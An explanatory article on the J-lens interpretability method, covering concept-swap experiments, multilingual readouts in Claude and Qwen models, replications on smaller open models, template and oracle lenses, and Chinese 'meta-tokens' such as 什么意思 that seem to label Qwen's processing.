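These boundaries come mainly from statistics of the J-lens itself, so they could reflect the method more than the model. In one test of the lower boundary that didn't use the lens, the researchers replaced a country's name in a sentence with a blend of two countries' input vectors and varied the proportions. In the early layers, the hidden state followed the proportions smoothly. From around layer 38 on the same 0–100 scale, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched abruptly between them, so the lower boundary does seem to reflect a change in the model. The upper boundary is less well defined, because next-token predictions sometimes appear in the workspace layers too.

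Other models may divide less neatly. When Nanda and two collaborators repeated the analysis on Qwen3.6-27B, the workspace seemed to consist of two or three overlapping bands.

### Swapping one concept for another

A readout alone can't show that the model uses the concept it names. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a plain-language summary of the research, compares the possibility to a scoreboard, which tracks a game without affecting it. To rule this out, the researchers exchange two concepts in the hidden state and see whether the answer follows. For a concept *s* in the hidden state and a replacement *r*, the swap is

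$$c = V^\dagger h, \qquad h_{\text{new}} = h + V\left(\sigma(c) - c\right)$$

The two columns of the matrix *V* are the J-lens vectors of *s* and *r*. Multiplying the hidden state *h* by the pseudoinverse V† gives *c*, the amounts of the two vectors that together come closest to *h*, and σ swaps those amounts. The formula subtracts the original amounts from *h* and adds the swapped ones, which leaves the part of *h* at right angles to both vectors unchanged.

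For example, let the vector for "big" be (1, 0, 0), the vector for "long" be (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the hidden state be (3.3, 0.4, 5). The hidden state contains 3 units of "big" and 0.5 of "long", plus a third coordinate of 5 that belongs to neither. The pseudoinverse finds these amounts by accounting for the overlap between the two vectors, whereas a dot product would give 2.3 for "long" instead of 0.5. After the swap, the hidden state contains 0.5 units of "big" and 3 of "long", which makes it (2.3, 2.4, 5).

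With the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the J-lens returned "spider" in the middle layers of Sonnet 4.5. Replacing "spider" with "ant" at every position changed the model's answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such two-step questions, replacing the word with a random one from the same category produced the matching answer in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

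The vector for "spider" might already contain some of the answer 8, in which case the swap would have inserted a 6 directly. If so, swapping the intermediate concepts should work at the same depth as swapping the answers. In Sonnet 4.5, swapping the concepts worked earlier, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth, so the model evidently used the concept before it had the answer.

One swap can also change several answers. Swapping France for China made the model give Beijing as the capital, Chinese as the language and Asia as the continent. Such swaps succeeded in 42 of 48 trials with facts about countries, but in none of 48 with relations between numbers. They tended to fail where the original concept was only weakly present in the readout. The model may handle small numbers outside the workspace, or represent them along directions that don't match their tokens.

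A hidden state contains much more than these word-like directions, but they have a disproportionately large effect on reasoning that passes through an intermediate concept. About 25 J-lens vectors are typically active at once in the workspace layers, and they account for less than 10% of the variation in the hidden state. To find out what the rest contributes, Gurnee and colleagues averaged hidden states over many prompts that implied the same intermediate concept, then split each average into a few J-lens vectors and a remainder. Swapping the J-lens part changed the answer in 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder, which held most of the variation, changed it in 28%. That figure fell to 6% when they held the concept's J-lens components at their original values, so most of the remainder's effect had come from later layers writing the concept back into those components.

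### English words behind a Chinese answer

In one experiment, researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 in Chinese for the opposite of 小 ("small"), and it answered 大 ("big"). In the model's middle layers, the J-lens returned the English words "big" and "bigger", along with the Chinese answer and the word "Chinese". When the researchers swapped "big" and "bigger" for "long" and "longer", the answer changed from 大 to 长 ("long").

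This is stronger evidence than a readout, because it shows that directions named by English words can determine a Chinese answer. It also suggests that the model represents the concept separately from the output language, since the swap changed the answer's meaning but left it in Chinese. But it doesn't show that the concept is stored in English, because if the vectors for "big" and 大 overlap, as they do in the toy model, the swap also changes the component along 大. Nanda expects such an overlap. He adds that English tokens might rank higher simply because their rows in the unembedding matrix are longer, although on balance he thinks the results favour English as the default.

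Some readouts from the model's components are consistent with the idea that it combines a concept with a language. Gurnee and colleagues examined features of a *transcoder*, a network trained to imitate part of a layer using units that are easier to interpret. They applied the J-lens separately to what each feature responds to and what it adds to the residual stream. One feature responds to "water" in several languages, including "água" and "eau", and to common French words such as "avec", then writes "eau". Similar features write the beginnings of the French words for "love" and "game". Such a feature needs both the meaning, which can come from any of several languages, and some sign of French.

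The J-lens can also return non-English words when the text is entirely English. In a safety test, Claude Opus 4.5 read fabricated search results about Anthropic and did not mention them in its reply. At a position inside the results, the lens returned "fake", "injection" and "fraud", along with the Chinese character for "fake". Because the concept had labels in both English and Chinese, choosing either as the language of the thought would be arbitrary.

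### Naming Spanish and writing Spanish

The name of a language can also be an internal handle. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 eight short passages whose language was obvious but never stated, and set several tasks for each. They then swapped the name of the passage's language for another at the tokens of the question. With a Spanish passage, swapping "Spanish" for "French" had these effects:

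| Task | Original answer | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language partway through | Yes | Yes |

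Across the eight passages, the swap changed nearly every answer that named the language or drew an inference from it. It had little effect on how the model continued the passage or whether it noticed a sentence in another language. The language's name appeared in the readouts about equally often in all these tasks. The word "Spanish" in a readout therefore doesn't reliably show that the model is using it in the current task, even when other tasks show that it can.

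The researchers conclude that the model writes Spanish automatically, bypassing the workspace. In a broader experiment that supports this, they removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at each position, except those for words the model was about to output. Sonnet 4.5 still classified sentiment and extracted answers from passages about as well as before, but its scores on translation and two-step reasoning fell well below those of the intact Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Fluency in a language and the use of a concept across languages appear to depend on different parts of the hidden state, at least in a model of this size.

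### Results on smaller and open models

Anthropic released code for the J-lens, and the website Neuronpedia offers ready-made lenses for 36 open models, so outside researchers could soon check the results. Nanda and his collaborators, who had an advance draft, fitted a lens for Qwen3.6-27B on only 25 prompts. The multilingual experiments worked, both for reading the concept and for changing the answer. A test in which the model had to recognise a misspelled word also worked. Swaps also weakly affected what the model said it was thinking of.

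The results on two-step questions were less convincing. Swapping the intermediate concept changed the answer, but swapping the answer itself always worked better. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy. If the vector for Paris is roughly the vector for France plus a general direction for capital cities, the model may not need to identify France first. Experiments on poetry and arithmetic failed altogether, perhaps because of errors in the replication or because Qwen is a weaker model than Claude. The replication supports the central claim that the J-lens finds concepts the model uses, with stronger evidence for the multilingual results than for those on multi-step reasoning.

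A replication on GPT-2, a much smaller and older model, failed. In the version with 124 million parameters, the logit lens ranked the model's own next token higher than the J-lens did at all 11 layers tested. In the version with 355 million, it did so at 22 of 23 layers and nearly tied at the other. Fitting the J-lens on 150 text sequences instead of 30 made no real difference. Leaving out the first tokens of each sequence, which often have unusually large hidden states, improved the J-lens's rankings at early layers up to twentyfold, but the logit lens still did better at every layer.

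The metric explains part of this failure. Next-token prediction is what the J-lens does worst on Sonnet 4.5, so scoring below the logit lens on that task in GPT-2 is little evidence about whether it can find intermediate concepts. The logit lens is also a strong baseline on GPT-2, where it works better than on models such as BLOOM. But the J-lens was also worse at predicting tokens one to five places further ahead, which is harder to explain because its matrix averages over effects on later tokens.

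Model size probably matters too. *JLence*, a reproduction on four Qwen and Gemma models of up to 9 billion parameters, compared each lens's top token with the model's prediction. In the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the logit lens matched or beat the J-lens. In the 7-billion-parameter version, the J-lens agreed with the model more often, at 11% against 3% for the logit lens at layer 19. Size can't be the whole explanation, since the J-lens falls behind again on next-token prediction in Sonnet 4.5. The prompt also matters. When the 1.5-billion-parameter model was asked for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, the J-lens ranked "Paris" in its top five within the first 14 layers. In the middle layers, the logit lens ranked it between about 170th and 8,000th.

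*JLence* did not reproduce the contrast between naming Spanish and writing it. In models of 1.5, 7 and 9 billion parameters, swapping Spanish for French changed the language the model named, but it also turned the continuation into fluent French. In a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, swapping France for China also affected an unrelated fact, and the model gave Beijing as the capital of Germany with a probability of 72%. *JLence* attributes the difference to scale, suggesting that small models use these directions for everything. The swaps may also have been too strong, since Neuronpedia found that swaps in smaller models easily overshoot unless they cover fewer layers. Until someone tests which explanation is right, the Spanish result is best treated as a finding about large Claude models.

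### Concepts longer than one token

Each J-lens vector belongs to one token, so the J-lens, like other vocabulary projections, can't return a whole word that spans several tokens. On a question whose hidden intermediate step was photosynthesis, the best it could return was the fragment "phot". Blackmail appeared as "black", which a reader has to recognise as the start of a longer word. The limit also affects interventions. Swapping along the first fragments of "Tchaikovsky" and "Beethoven" doesn't change an answer about the composer.

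This limit affects some languages more than others. If only Chinese has a single token for a concept, the lens can name that concept only in Chinese. Some of Qwen's tokens for Chinese phrases appear in the lens's readouts as labels for what the model is doing.

Gurnee and colleagues tried two ways around the problem. Their *template lens* starts from a list of about 12,700 common words. For each word, Claude writes short passages that stop just before the word would appear, without ever using it. The researchers run the model on these passages and average the hidden states at the last position. They then turn the average into a direction:

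$$t_w = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_w - \mu)$$

Here μ_w is the average for the word *w* and μ is the average for all words. The covariance matrix Σ measures how the hidden states vary across the passages, and multiplying by its inverse gives less weight to directions in which they vary a lot. The small term λI keeps the calculation stable. The result is the direction that best separates passages leading up to the word from other passages.

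The template lens returned the full words "photosynthesis" and "blackmail". Swapping the template for Tchaikovsky with the one for Beethoven changed the model's answer about the composer's nationality from Russian to German. In tests with intermediate concepts of one to four tokens, the template lens's success stayed roughly constant, while the J-lens's success fell sharply as the concepts got longer.

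The template lens has several faults, however. Like the tuned lens, it learns from what precedes a word rather than from the effect of a change, and it sometimes jumps to the answer in early layers. Some words appear in many of its readouts for no apparent reason, and the researchers removed them from the list. Even at the final layer, its top ten words included the model's next word only 67% of the time. The mathematical link to the J-lens is also loose. It relies on Stein's lemma, a theorem that relates average slopes to averages of this kind when the data follow a normal distribution. Ostrow and colleagues, who criticise another use of the lemma for the J-lens, note that hidden states are far from normal and contain a few values orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Someone also has to choose the words in advance, and that choice determines which languages can appear in a readout.

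The *oracle lens* doesn't need a list. The researchers trained a model to turn any phrase into a template-like direction. They then used reinforcement learning to train a second model, the oracle, to propose phrases whose directions add up to approximately a given hidden state. When Haiku 4.5 read a message from a user who had taken a dangerous dose of a painkiller, the oracle returned "this dosage be toxic". This phrase connects the danger to the dose, which a list of separate words can't do.

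Its directions explained only 31% of the variation in the hidden states, after an adjustment that puts all directions on an equal scale. At most positions, the phrases only predicted the upcoming text. The method also takes much more compute, because it requires training two extra models. Those models have their own language biases, so if the oracle describes a hidden state in English, the English may come from the oracle's training and not from the model it describes.

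## Chinese tokens that label what Qwen is doing

The J-lens can return a whole phrase only if the model's vocabulary has a single token for it, as Qwen's does for 什么意思 ("what does this mean"). Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia came across this token during their replication on Qwen3.6-27B. It ranked high in readouts for English text that contained no Chinese and no such question. They call it a *meta-token* because it names the kind of processing under way rather than something in the text. By their definition, a meta-token should correspond to something causal in the model, but the token's own direction doesn't have to be causal.

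### Where "what does this mean" appears

The team fitted their lens on 25 sequences of 128 tokens, mainly from the Pile, a large collection of mostly English text. They measured effects at the second-to-last layer, as Anthropic did, and skipped the first four tokens of each sequence. If anything, the English text should have made Chinese labels less likely, since *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) reports that fitting a lens on Chinese instead of English text can turn a Latin-script readout into a Chinese one. The meta-tokens were even more common in readouts from the official lens for this model, so they are not an artifact of fitting the lens on so little text.

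The team studied 什么意思 together with three other tokens that behaved much like it. Two of them, 是什么意思 and 是何含义, are also ways to ask what something means. The third, 这句话, means "this sentence".

The team first saw the meta-tokens after a line of verse, "the drummer boy kept the marching column in line,". The text could be prose up to the comma, but the line break that follows makes a poem or song much more likely, which changes what should come next. At the line break, the lens returned the meta-tokens, and shortly afterwards "poem" or "song". When the prompt began with "A poem:", words for the genre mostly replaced the meta-tokens.

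These tokens also appeared in crossword clues, tweets, wordplay and short sentences without context, but much less often in Wikipedia articles. They tended to appear on punctuation, and were strongest on paragraph breaks in Wikipedia text and on line breaks in chats. This fits an existing hypothesis that models use punctuation to store a summary of the text before it.

One example in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* is a string of random keystrokes, which has no hidden meaning, so Nanda leaves open whether the tokens mark an attempt to interpret the text, a side effect of that attempt, or confusion. It is also unclear whether the right genre usually follows the tokens in the readout, as it did in the drummer boy example.

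### Making the model miss a pun

To test whether the tokens' directions matter, the team steered against their J-lens vectors in three tasks with two prompts each. The model had to notice a pun, continue a poem in rhyme, or respond playfully to a sentence marked "(wordplay)". The team subtracted each layer's own vector at every position for the poems, and at the punctuation and the chat markers after it for the other tasks. For each prompt and vector, they used the greatest strength at which the model stayed coherent. They sampled 50 responses per prompt, and a language model judged how often the coherent, on-topic ones recognised the context.

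One prompt was "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat." Normally, Qwen called this a classic pun and explained the two meanings of "beat". With the meta-tokens' directions subtracted, it called the egg "a nutritional powerhouse that's hard to beat for breakfast" and listed the health benefits without mentioning the pun.

Steering against the meta-tokens consistently lowered the recognition rate. Subtracting the direction of a random token, at a similarly chosen strength, had little or no effect. The results were the same whether the team steered at all the workspace layers or only at those where the meta-tokens ranked in the top ten.

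Steering with the random token did not make Qwen literal-minded, so not every large push has this effect. But the random token's direction probably has little to do with what the model is computing on these prompts. A stricter control would use a direction that is equally active on them but unrelated to interpretation. The team also tested only a few prompts, which they picked because the meta-tokens were prominent, not because steering worked. They selected the published responses to illustrate the effect.

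Those responses leave some doubt about what the direction does. In the poetry example, the steered model still wrote something like verse, but it stopped rhyming. In one wordplay example, the prompt was "Cats are my favorite animal (wordplay)." Qwen normally answered with puns such as "purr-fect", but the steered model wrote plainly about cats. The prompt already gave the context, so the steered model can't simply have failed to infer it. Perhaps the direction has as much to do with playfulness, or with attention to wording, as with resolving ambiguity.

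Steering at any single position did not work. Ablation, which removes exactly as much of the J-lens vector as the hidden state contains, generally did not work either. The team's explanation is that the J-lens vector only approximates the direction the model uses.

As a made-up example, suppose the hidden state contains 4 units of the true direction, and the J-lens vector has length one and a cosine of 0.5 with the true direction. The hidden state then contains 4 × 0.5 = 2 units of the J-lens vector. Removing them takes away only 2 × 0.5 = 1 unit of the true direction and leaves 3. Canceling the concept completely would require subtracting 8 units of the J-lens vector, which would also push the hidden state about 6.9 units in a direction unrelated to the concept.

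The failure of ablation weakens the steering result but doesn't refute it. Negative steering strong enough to cancel the concept may also disturb much else, as Nanda acknowledges. A more accurate vector would make ablation a better test. The same team's *R-lens* (2026) changes how the J-lens computes its slopes, to reduce errors that build up over many layers. On nearly all the models tested, ablating an intermediate concept's R-lens vector lowered accuracy on two-step questions more than ablating its J-lens vector did. If ablating the R-lens vector for 什么意思 also made Qwen miss puns, the case for a causal role would be much stronger.

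### Hedging

In later work, the team found a similar token for uncertainty. When Qwen3.6-27B reads an open-ended question with several reasonable answers, 大概率 ("most likely", literally "high probability") often appears in the workspace layers. The model then tends to list several options and explain that none is the single correct answer.

When asked where John went for more pencils after running out, Qwen normally said that there were "several logical places" and began a list. When the team subtracted the direction for 大概率, it replied, "He went to the stationery store." On each of five such prompts, the model committed to a single answer less than 12% of the time without steering. Steering made it do so significantly more often, and random directions did not have this effect.

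Two features of the experiment suggest that steering didn't simply make the model avoid phrases such as "most likely". The grader judged whether the response committed to one answer, not whether it contained hedging words. The team also steered only while the model processed the prompt, so they weren't directly suppressing words as the model generated them.

The label 大概率 ("high probability") fits only loosely. Taking it literally, a reader might have expected the opposite behaviour, because a high probability is a reason to commit to an answer. It makes more sense as a word people use to qualify a statement. Without the steering experiment, it would have been hard to tell which reading was right.

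### A useful label with an inactive direction

Not all of Qwen's meta-tokens are Chinese. When the team gave the model prompts such as "The LCM of 27 and 90 is", the token "gcd" appeared in the workspace layers. The LCM, or least common multiple, is the smallest number that both numbers divide. One way to find it uses the greatest common divisor, or GCD:

$$\text{lcm}(a,b) = \frac{a \times b}{\gcd(a,b)}$$

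For 27 and 90, the product is 2,430 and the GCD is 9, so the LCM is 2,430 / 9 = 270. The token "gcd" appeared on every LCM question tested, which suggested that Qwen might be using this formula.

The J-lens vector for "gcd" was not causal, so the team looked for the *value* of the GCD instead. They generated pairs of numbers between 10 and 120 whose GCD was between 2 and 10. For each GCD, they averaged the hidden state at the last token of 20 prompts and subtracted the average over all the GCDs. This gave them one direction for each GCD value.

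These directions affected the answer. Subtracting the direction for the correct GCD made Qwen give a wrong number. Swapping it for the direction of another GCD, the same kind of swap that turned "spider" into "ant", changed the LCM as the formula predicts. When 9 was swapped for 3, Qwen gave the LCM of 27 and 90 as 810, which is 2,430 divided by 3. A second method, which removed the old direction and added a multiple of the new one, served as a check on the swap.

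One possible confound is that pairs with a small GCD tend to have a large LCM, because all the numbers came from the same range, so the direction for 3 may partly represent "a larger answer". That could explain a higher number, but it is unlikely to explain one exactly three times the original. The result is good evidence that Qwen computes the LCM at least partly from the GCD, though the team doesn't claim that this is the only method Qwen uses.

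The word "gcd" was therefore a correct label for the calculation, even though changing the hidden state along its direction did nothing. Someone who tested only the J-lens vector would have wrongly dismissed the label. It is just as easy to accept a label wrongly. The tokens "stack" and "xor" appear when Qwen checks whether parentheses balance or looks for repeated items, which programmers often do with a stack or the XOR operation. The team has not tested whether Qwen also uses these methods or has only learned to associate the words with the problems.

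### Searching for more

The GCD and hedging cases came from an automated search for meta-tokens. The team ran the J-lens over 500 to 1,000 samples from each of many datasets, including general text in six languages, factual questions, school mathematics, legal cases, news and coding sessions. They counted a token as present if it ranked in the top 20 at any layer from about 20 to 62. A language model then proposed candidates and guessed what computation each one labelled.

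The team kept only candidate tokens that recurred across many samples. They focused on line breaks, punctuation and the markers that separate turns in a chat, where many of the interesting tokens had appeared. They discarded tokens that a simple classifier could predict from the surface of the text, and used a language model to pick out tokens with no obvious relation to their context. People then inspected the remaining candidates.

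Only a handful of candidates remained, which disappointed the team. They suspect that the model has similar concepts without dedicated tokens. That may be right, but the search would have given the same result if Qwen had few such concepts.

The team has published some of the remaining candidates without fully validating them. The token 追问 ("to press with further questions") appears when a user keeps following up, 反问 ("to ask in reply") appears on rhetorical questions such as "This endpoint isn't called. Remove it?", and 引用 ("to cite") appears on accounts of legal cases. These seem apt. The token 更新于, which appears when a user asks for code to be replaced, is less convincing. The team translates it as "to replace the old with new", but it normally means "updated on", used before a date. The lens shows the top 20 tokens at each of about 43 layers, or up to 860 entries for every position in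 the text, so some will look relevant by chance, and a generous translation makes that more likely.

### Chinese thoughts or missing English phrases

Chinese packs more meaning into a token than English does, so Qwen's vocabulary has single Chinese tokens for some complex ideas that English has to split across several. Nanda and his collaborators prefer this explanation for the Chinese tokens to the view that Qwen, a Chinese model, works out in Chinese what an English sentence means. The model may represent a complex idea in a way that belongs to no language, and the lens returns Chinese because only Chinese has a suitable token.

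The vocabulary makes this plausible, since a token can span several Chinese words but not several English ones. Qwen2, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 use a vocabulary of roughly 151,000 tokens, smaller than Qwen3.6's, and Zhang and colleagues count about 25,000 Chinese tokens in it. According to Qwen, a token in the older vocabulary covers 1.5 to 1.8 Chinese characters on average, so a single token for a five-character question such as 是什么意思 is unusual even in Chinese.

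There is also direct evidence that the J-lens misses longer expressions in this model. In *Template lens* (2026), the pseudonymous developer ec75hash tested it on 12 words and names, using passages that lead up to them. The lens ranked the first token of the expected expression in its top ten in 92% of cases for one-token expressions, 67% for two tokens, 33% for three and 0% for four. The sample is tiny, and the four-token items were "Tchaikovsky" and "eavesdropping", whose first tokens are only fragments. An English question would begin with a whole word, but "what" alone would tell a researcher very little.

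If Qwen thinks in Chinese, Chinese labels should be common even for concepts that have a good English token. If phrase density is the whole explanation, those concepts should usually get English labels, and Chinese labels should be the norm only where English has no single token.

The drummer-boy readout favours the phrase-density explanation. The question about meaning appeared in Chinese, but "poem" and "song" appeared in English, although Chinese has short, common words for both. "Gcd", "stack" and "xor" also fit this explanation, as does the team's replication of Anthropic's multilingual tests, which succeeded with English words for the concepts.

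Other readouts fit less well because English has short words for the same concepts. With the R-lens, 颜色的 ("of colour") appeared just after the English word "color". In *JLence*, Qwen2.5-7B's English answer to a question about its fears was "Darkness", while the J-lens returned 未知 ("unknown"). On the same question, the readout for Google's Gemma 2 9B included the English word "Unknown". This difference looks like a real tendency towards Chinese in Qwen, though it comes from only one question. The candidate 引用 also has short English equivalents, "cite" and "quote".

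Studies with the logit lens also suggest a mixture. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) examined Qwen3 as it began to write its reasoning. Its layers contained many Chinese tokens but shifted to English earlier than those of two models adapted to Japanese. The evidence for Chinese is weak because the researchers identified it by eye, and Chinese and Japanese share many characters. Chinese tokens in early layers may also be meaningless, since the J-lens's noise there includes 锁定 ("locking") and half of the Chinese word for "awkward".

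The most informative comparison is with a direction that researchers found without using any token. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) inserted arithmetic errors such as 3 + 4 = 6 into models' written reasoning. The models often reached the right final answer even though the error remained in the text. The DeepSeek models tested did so in 55% to 78% of cases on school mathematics problems. The researchers averaged the hidden states over these recovered answers and subtracted the average for ordinary correct answers. Adding this "critique vector" made the models better at detecting mistakes, and subtracting it made them worse.

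They then decoded the vector with the logit lens. These were the top six tokens in R1-32B, a version of Qwen2.5 that DeepSeek trained to reason:

| Token | Meaning | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | | 2.68 |
| 但实际上 | but actually | 2.65 |
| 却 | but, yet | 2.64 |
| however | | 2.60 |
| but | | 2.58 |
| 不过 | however | 2.57 |

In Qwen3-4B, the top tokens were "wrongly" and "Nope", followed by 而且还 ("and also"), so one causal direction had English and Chinese labels with almost equal scores. In R1-32B, the top label would have been Chinese if the vocabulary had lacked "Wait", and a reader might then have concluded that the model criticises itself in Chinese. Phrase density explains why 但实际上 ("but actually") has no single-token English equivalent, but not why 不过 ranks beside "however". Similar directions for words with the same meaning are enough to explain that ranking.

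Nanda suspects that English-centred models have meta-tokens too, but that single-token vectors can't reveal them. Nobody appears to have repeated the pun or hedging experiments on another model. The closest evidence comes from *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026), which presents *Concept Lens*, a method that can return phrases. The method has the model complete high-ranking tokens from the J-lens or R-lens into candidate concepts. It then derives a direction for each candidate from the model's hidden states on a short text that mentions it, and ranks the candidates by how well their directions match the hidden state under study.

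In Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, "humour or irony" ranked 3rd when a phrase was sarcastic and 4,930th when the same phrase was sincere. This resembles the pun case, although Llama has no special connection to Chinese. In another pair of prompts, the model answered "Noor is the youngest" whether or not the statements contradicted each other, but the lens returned "contradiction between the statements" when they did and "youngest person" when they didn't.

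These examples support Nanda's suspicion that such labels are not peculiar to Qwen. They can't show which language a model prefers, because the instructions for proposing candidates were in English. Gong and colleagues didn't steer along these phrases, but they did swap other multi-token concepts, such as the unnamed subject of a riddle-like question. With the J-lens version, the new answer entered the top ten and the old one left it in 59.0% of trials on Llama-3.3-70B, but in only 15.7% on Qwen3.6-27B, the lowest rate of the five models. The same English phrases worked in 41.9% of trials on Qwen3-14B, so a preference for Chinese doesn't easily explain the low rate on Qwen3.6-27B.

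*J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, a collection released by Blank, now makes a more direct test possible. It includes a template lens for Qwen3.6-27B with a direction for the English phrase "what this means". If the phrase-density explanation is right, that direction should become active on the same puns, clues and line breaks as 什么意思, and subtracting it should make the model miss the egg joke as often as subtracting the Chinese direction does. If only the Chinese direction has these effects, the case that Qwen thinks in Chinese would be much stronger than it is now.

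## Whether the language of a readout is the language of the computation

Researchers fit the J-lens on a body of text, and the language of that text can determine the language of the readouts. *Sparse Readout Prism* shows this with two lenses for Qwen3.5-9B that differ only in their fitting text. One was fitted on 100 English prompts and the other on 100 Chinese prompts, all from C4, a large collection of web pages.

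### Two lenses on the same hidden states

The researchers applied both lenses to identical hidden states. One of their prompts was Anthropic's Chinese question about the opposite of 小 ("small"), which Qwen also answers with 大 ("big"). These were the top tokens and their probabilities:

| Layer | Lens fitted on English | Lens fitted on Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | large (40%) | 大的, "large" (36%) |
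| 26 | large (26%) | 大的, "large" (73%) |
| 29 | big (58%) | 大, "big" (93%) |
| Final | 大, "big" (98%) | 大, "big" (98%) |

Someone using only the first lens would have concluded that Qwen finds the answer in English and translates it at the end, while someone using only the second would have concluded that it works in Chinese.

The two lenses returned words in different scripts on 39 of the 80 prompts, including 9 of the 10 Chinese factual questions but none of the 10 translations from Chinese into English.

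With only 100 prompts per lens, some of the disagreement could be noise, but probably not much. In another model, Ministral-3-8B, the English and Chinese lenses gave different top tokens on every prompt at one layer. At that layer, two lenses fitted on different text in the same language differed on at most 10% of prompts. On Qwen, tripling the fitting text reduced the number of English–Chinese disagreements from 39 to 33, but raised the number from 73 to 76 for an English–German pair tested on 90 prompts.

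A likely reason is that the J-lens averages effects over its fitting text. Slightly strengthening the concept of bigness mostly makes 大 more likely in Chinese text and "big" more likely in English text, so the average leans towards the language of the fitting text. If Anthropic's lens for Sonnet 4.5 was fitted mostly on English text, its English readouts for a Chinese prompt are partly to be expected, whatever language the model works in. The logit lens has no fitting text, so this problem doesn't affect the English readouts that Wendler and colleagues found in Llama-2.

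The lens doesn't fully determine the language of the readout, however. The researchers also read a German prompt about the opposite of "klein" ("small") with lenses fitted on English, Chinese and German text. At layer 24, the German lens returned "groß" and the other two returned "large". At layer 26, all three returned "large". The fitting text can hardly explain why the German and Chinese lenses returned an English word, although both texts contained some stray English. English seems to have been the strongest language in that hidden state, but this is a single prompt.

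### What lies behind two different words

To find out what the two lenses have in common, the researchers break each token's score into parts. They train a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild its inputs from a small number of active features, on the rows of the unembedding matrix. Each feature is a direction, and each row becomes a combination of at most 128 or 256 of them, depending on the version. The score of a token *v* is then

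$$\text{score}(v) = \text{base} + \sum_i z_{v,i}\,(\tilde{h} \cdot d_i) + \text{residual}$$

Here *h̃* is the hidden state after the lens has mapped it to the final layer, *d_i* is the direction of feature *i*, and *z_{v,i}* is the amount of that feature in the token's row. The residual is what the features do not capture. The amounts *z_{v,i}* are the same for every prompt and every lens, so only the products *h̃ · d_i* change.

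The toy model needs just two features. The first, (1, 0), stands for bigness and the second, (0, 1), for whatever makes a word Chinese. The row for "big" is one unit of bigness, while the row for 大 is 0.9 units of bigness and 0.3 of Chineseness. With the hidden state (2, 1), the logit lens and the earlier lens that halves the second number give these scores:

| | Logit lens | Lens that halves the second number |
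|---|---|---|
| Score for "big" | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Score for 大 | 2.1 | 1.95 |
| Part of 大's score from bigness | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Part of 大's score from Chineseness | 0.3 | 0.15 |

大 still scores highest only if the lens keeps more than two-thirds of the second number. Whichever token scores highest, bigness supplies all of the score for "big" and at least 86% of the score for 大.

Something similar happened in Qwen3.5-9B with a Chinese sentence about the capital of the UK. The English lens returned "London" and the Chinese lens returned 伦敦 (London). A single feature supplied 75% of the features' total contribution to the "London" score and 63% of their total contribution to the 伦敦 score.

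The first version of *Sparse Readout Prism* stated that the same feature dominated under both lenses on 77 of the 80 prompts. Control comparisons with unrelated tokens and mismatched prompts produced no matches. But the rule for counting a prompt was generous, because the same feature had to dominate in only two of four layers, and these could include layers where both lenses returned the same word. A shared dominant feature is unsurprising in those layers.

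The revised version, from November 2026, drops this count and treats each layer separately. For the English and Chinese lenses on Qwen, the same feature dominated on 26% to 75% of prompts, depending on the layer. Where the top tokens differed, the same feature dominated in 44% of cases. For English and German lenses, the share reached 81% at one layer. Judging by the earlier checks, this is still far more agreement than chance would produce, but a shared feature explains many of the disagreements rather than nearly all of them.

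The method has other weaknesses. Across six models, when two tokens' scores were less than half a point apart, the features put them in the right order only 69% of the time, and the scores of two translations may well be that close. Training the features also involves some text, although the first version described them as free of any corpus. The researchers run each model on English Wikipedia passages and give extra weight to the tokens it predicts there, which could make the features represent English words more accurately than Chinese ones.

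The features also describe only the output side of the model. "Big" and 大 share a feature because their rows are similar, whereas "large" and "groß" had different dominant features in the German example. When the researchers removed a feature's direction from a hidden state, the scores changed roughly as predicted, but they did this after applying the lens and did not run the model's later layers. The documentation for *Sparse Readout Prism* warns that the features do not explain why a hidden state arose. The experiment is therefore good evidence that words in two languages can label one component, but it does not show what the model does with that component.

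### Similar rows, long rows and split characters

The logit lens also has problems. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda expects a word and its translation to have similar directions that differ mainly by a vector for the language. A small component would then determine which word ranks first, as in the toy model. The results for Qwen fit this. One feature carried both the English and the Chinese word on 61 of the 80 prompts under the English lens alone, and on 62 under the Chinese lens.

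Nanda's other objection is that English tokens may have slightly longer rows because they are more common. A token's score is the length of the hidden state times the length of the token's row times the cosine of the angle between them, so a longer row gives a more extreme score at the same angle. Longer rows would therefore give English tokens more than their share of places at the top of a ranking.

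A small difference in row length could have a large effect. Suppose that the scores of irrelevant tokens follow a normal distribution around zero. In a vocabulary of 248,320 tokens, about eight would score more than four standard deviations above zero by chance. If the English rows were 10% longer than the others, an English token would be more than four times as likely as another token to pass that threshold. It would also be more likely to get a very low score, but readers look only at the highest scores.

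The row lengths of the unembedding matrix are the same at every layer, so they could make English more prominent in Llama-2's middle layers and delay the switch to Chinese, but they could not cause the switch. They also can't explain why two lenses that use the same matrix disagree about the same hidden state. Nanda still leans towards thinking that English is Claude's default, but suspects that Chinese models use a mixture of Chinese and English.

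Characters that a tokenizer splits into bytes cause a different distortion. UTF-8, the standard way to store text, uses three bytes for each common Chinese character. In hexadecimal, 大 ("big") is E5 A4 A7 and 小 ("small") is E5 B0 8F. If a vocabulary has only single-byte tokens for these characters, the model has to begin both with E5, which also begins about 4,000 others. A readout with E5 at the top might show that the model is about to write Chinese, but a reader can't tell from E5 whether the character is 大 or 小. If the English word "big" appears a few places lower, it will be the only entry that makes sense, and the reader will probably conclude that the model is thinking in English.

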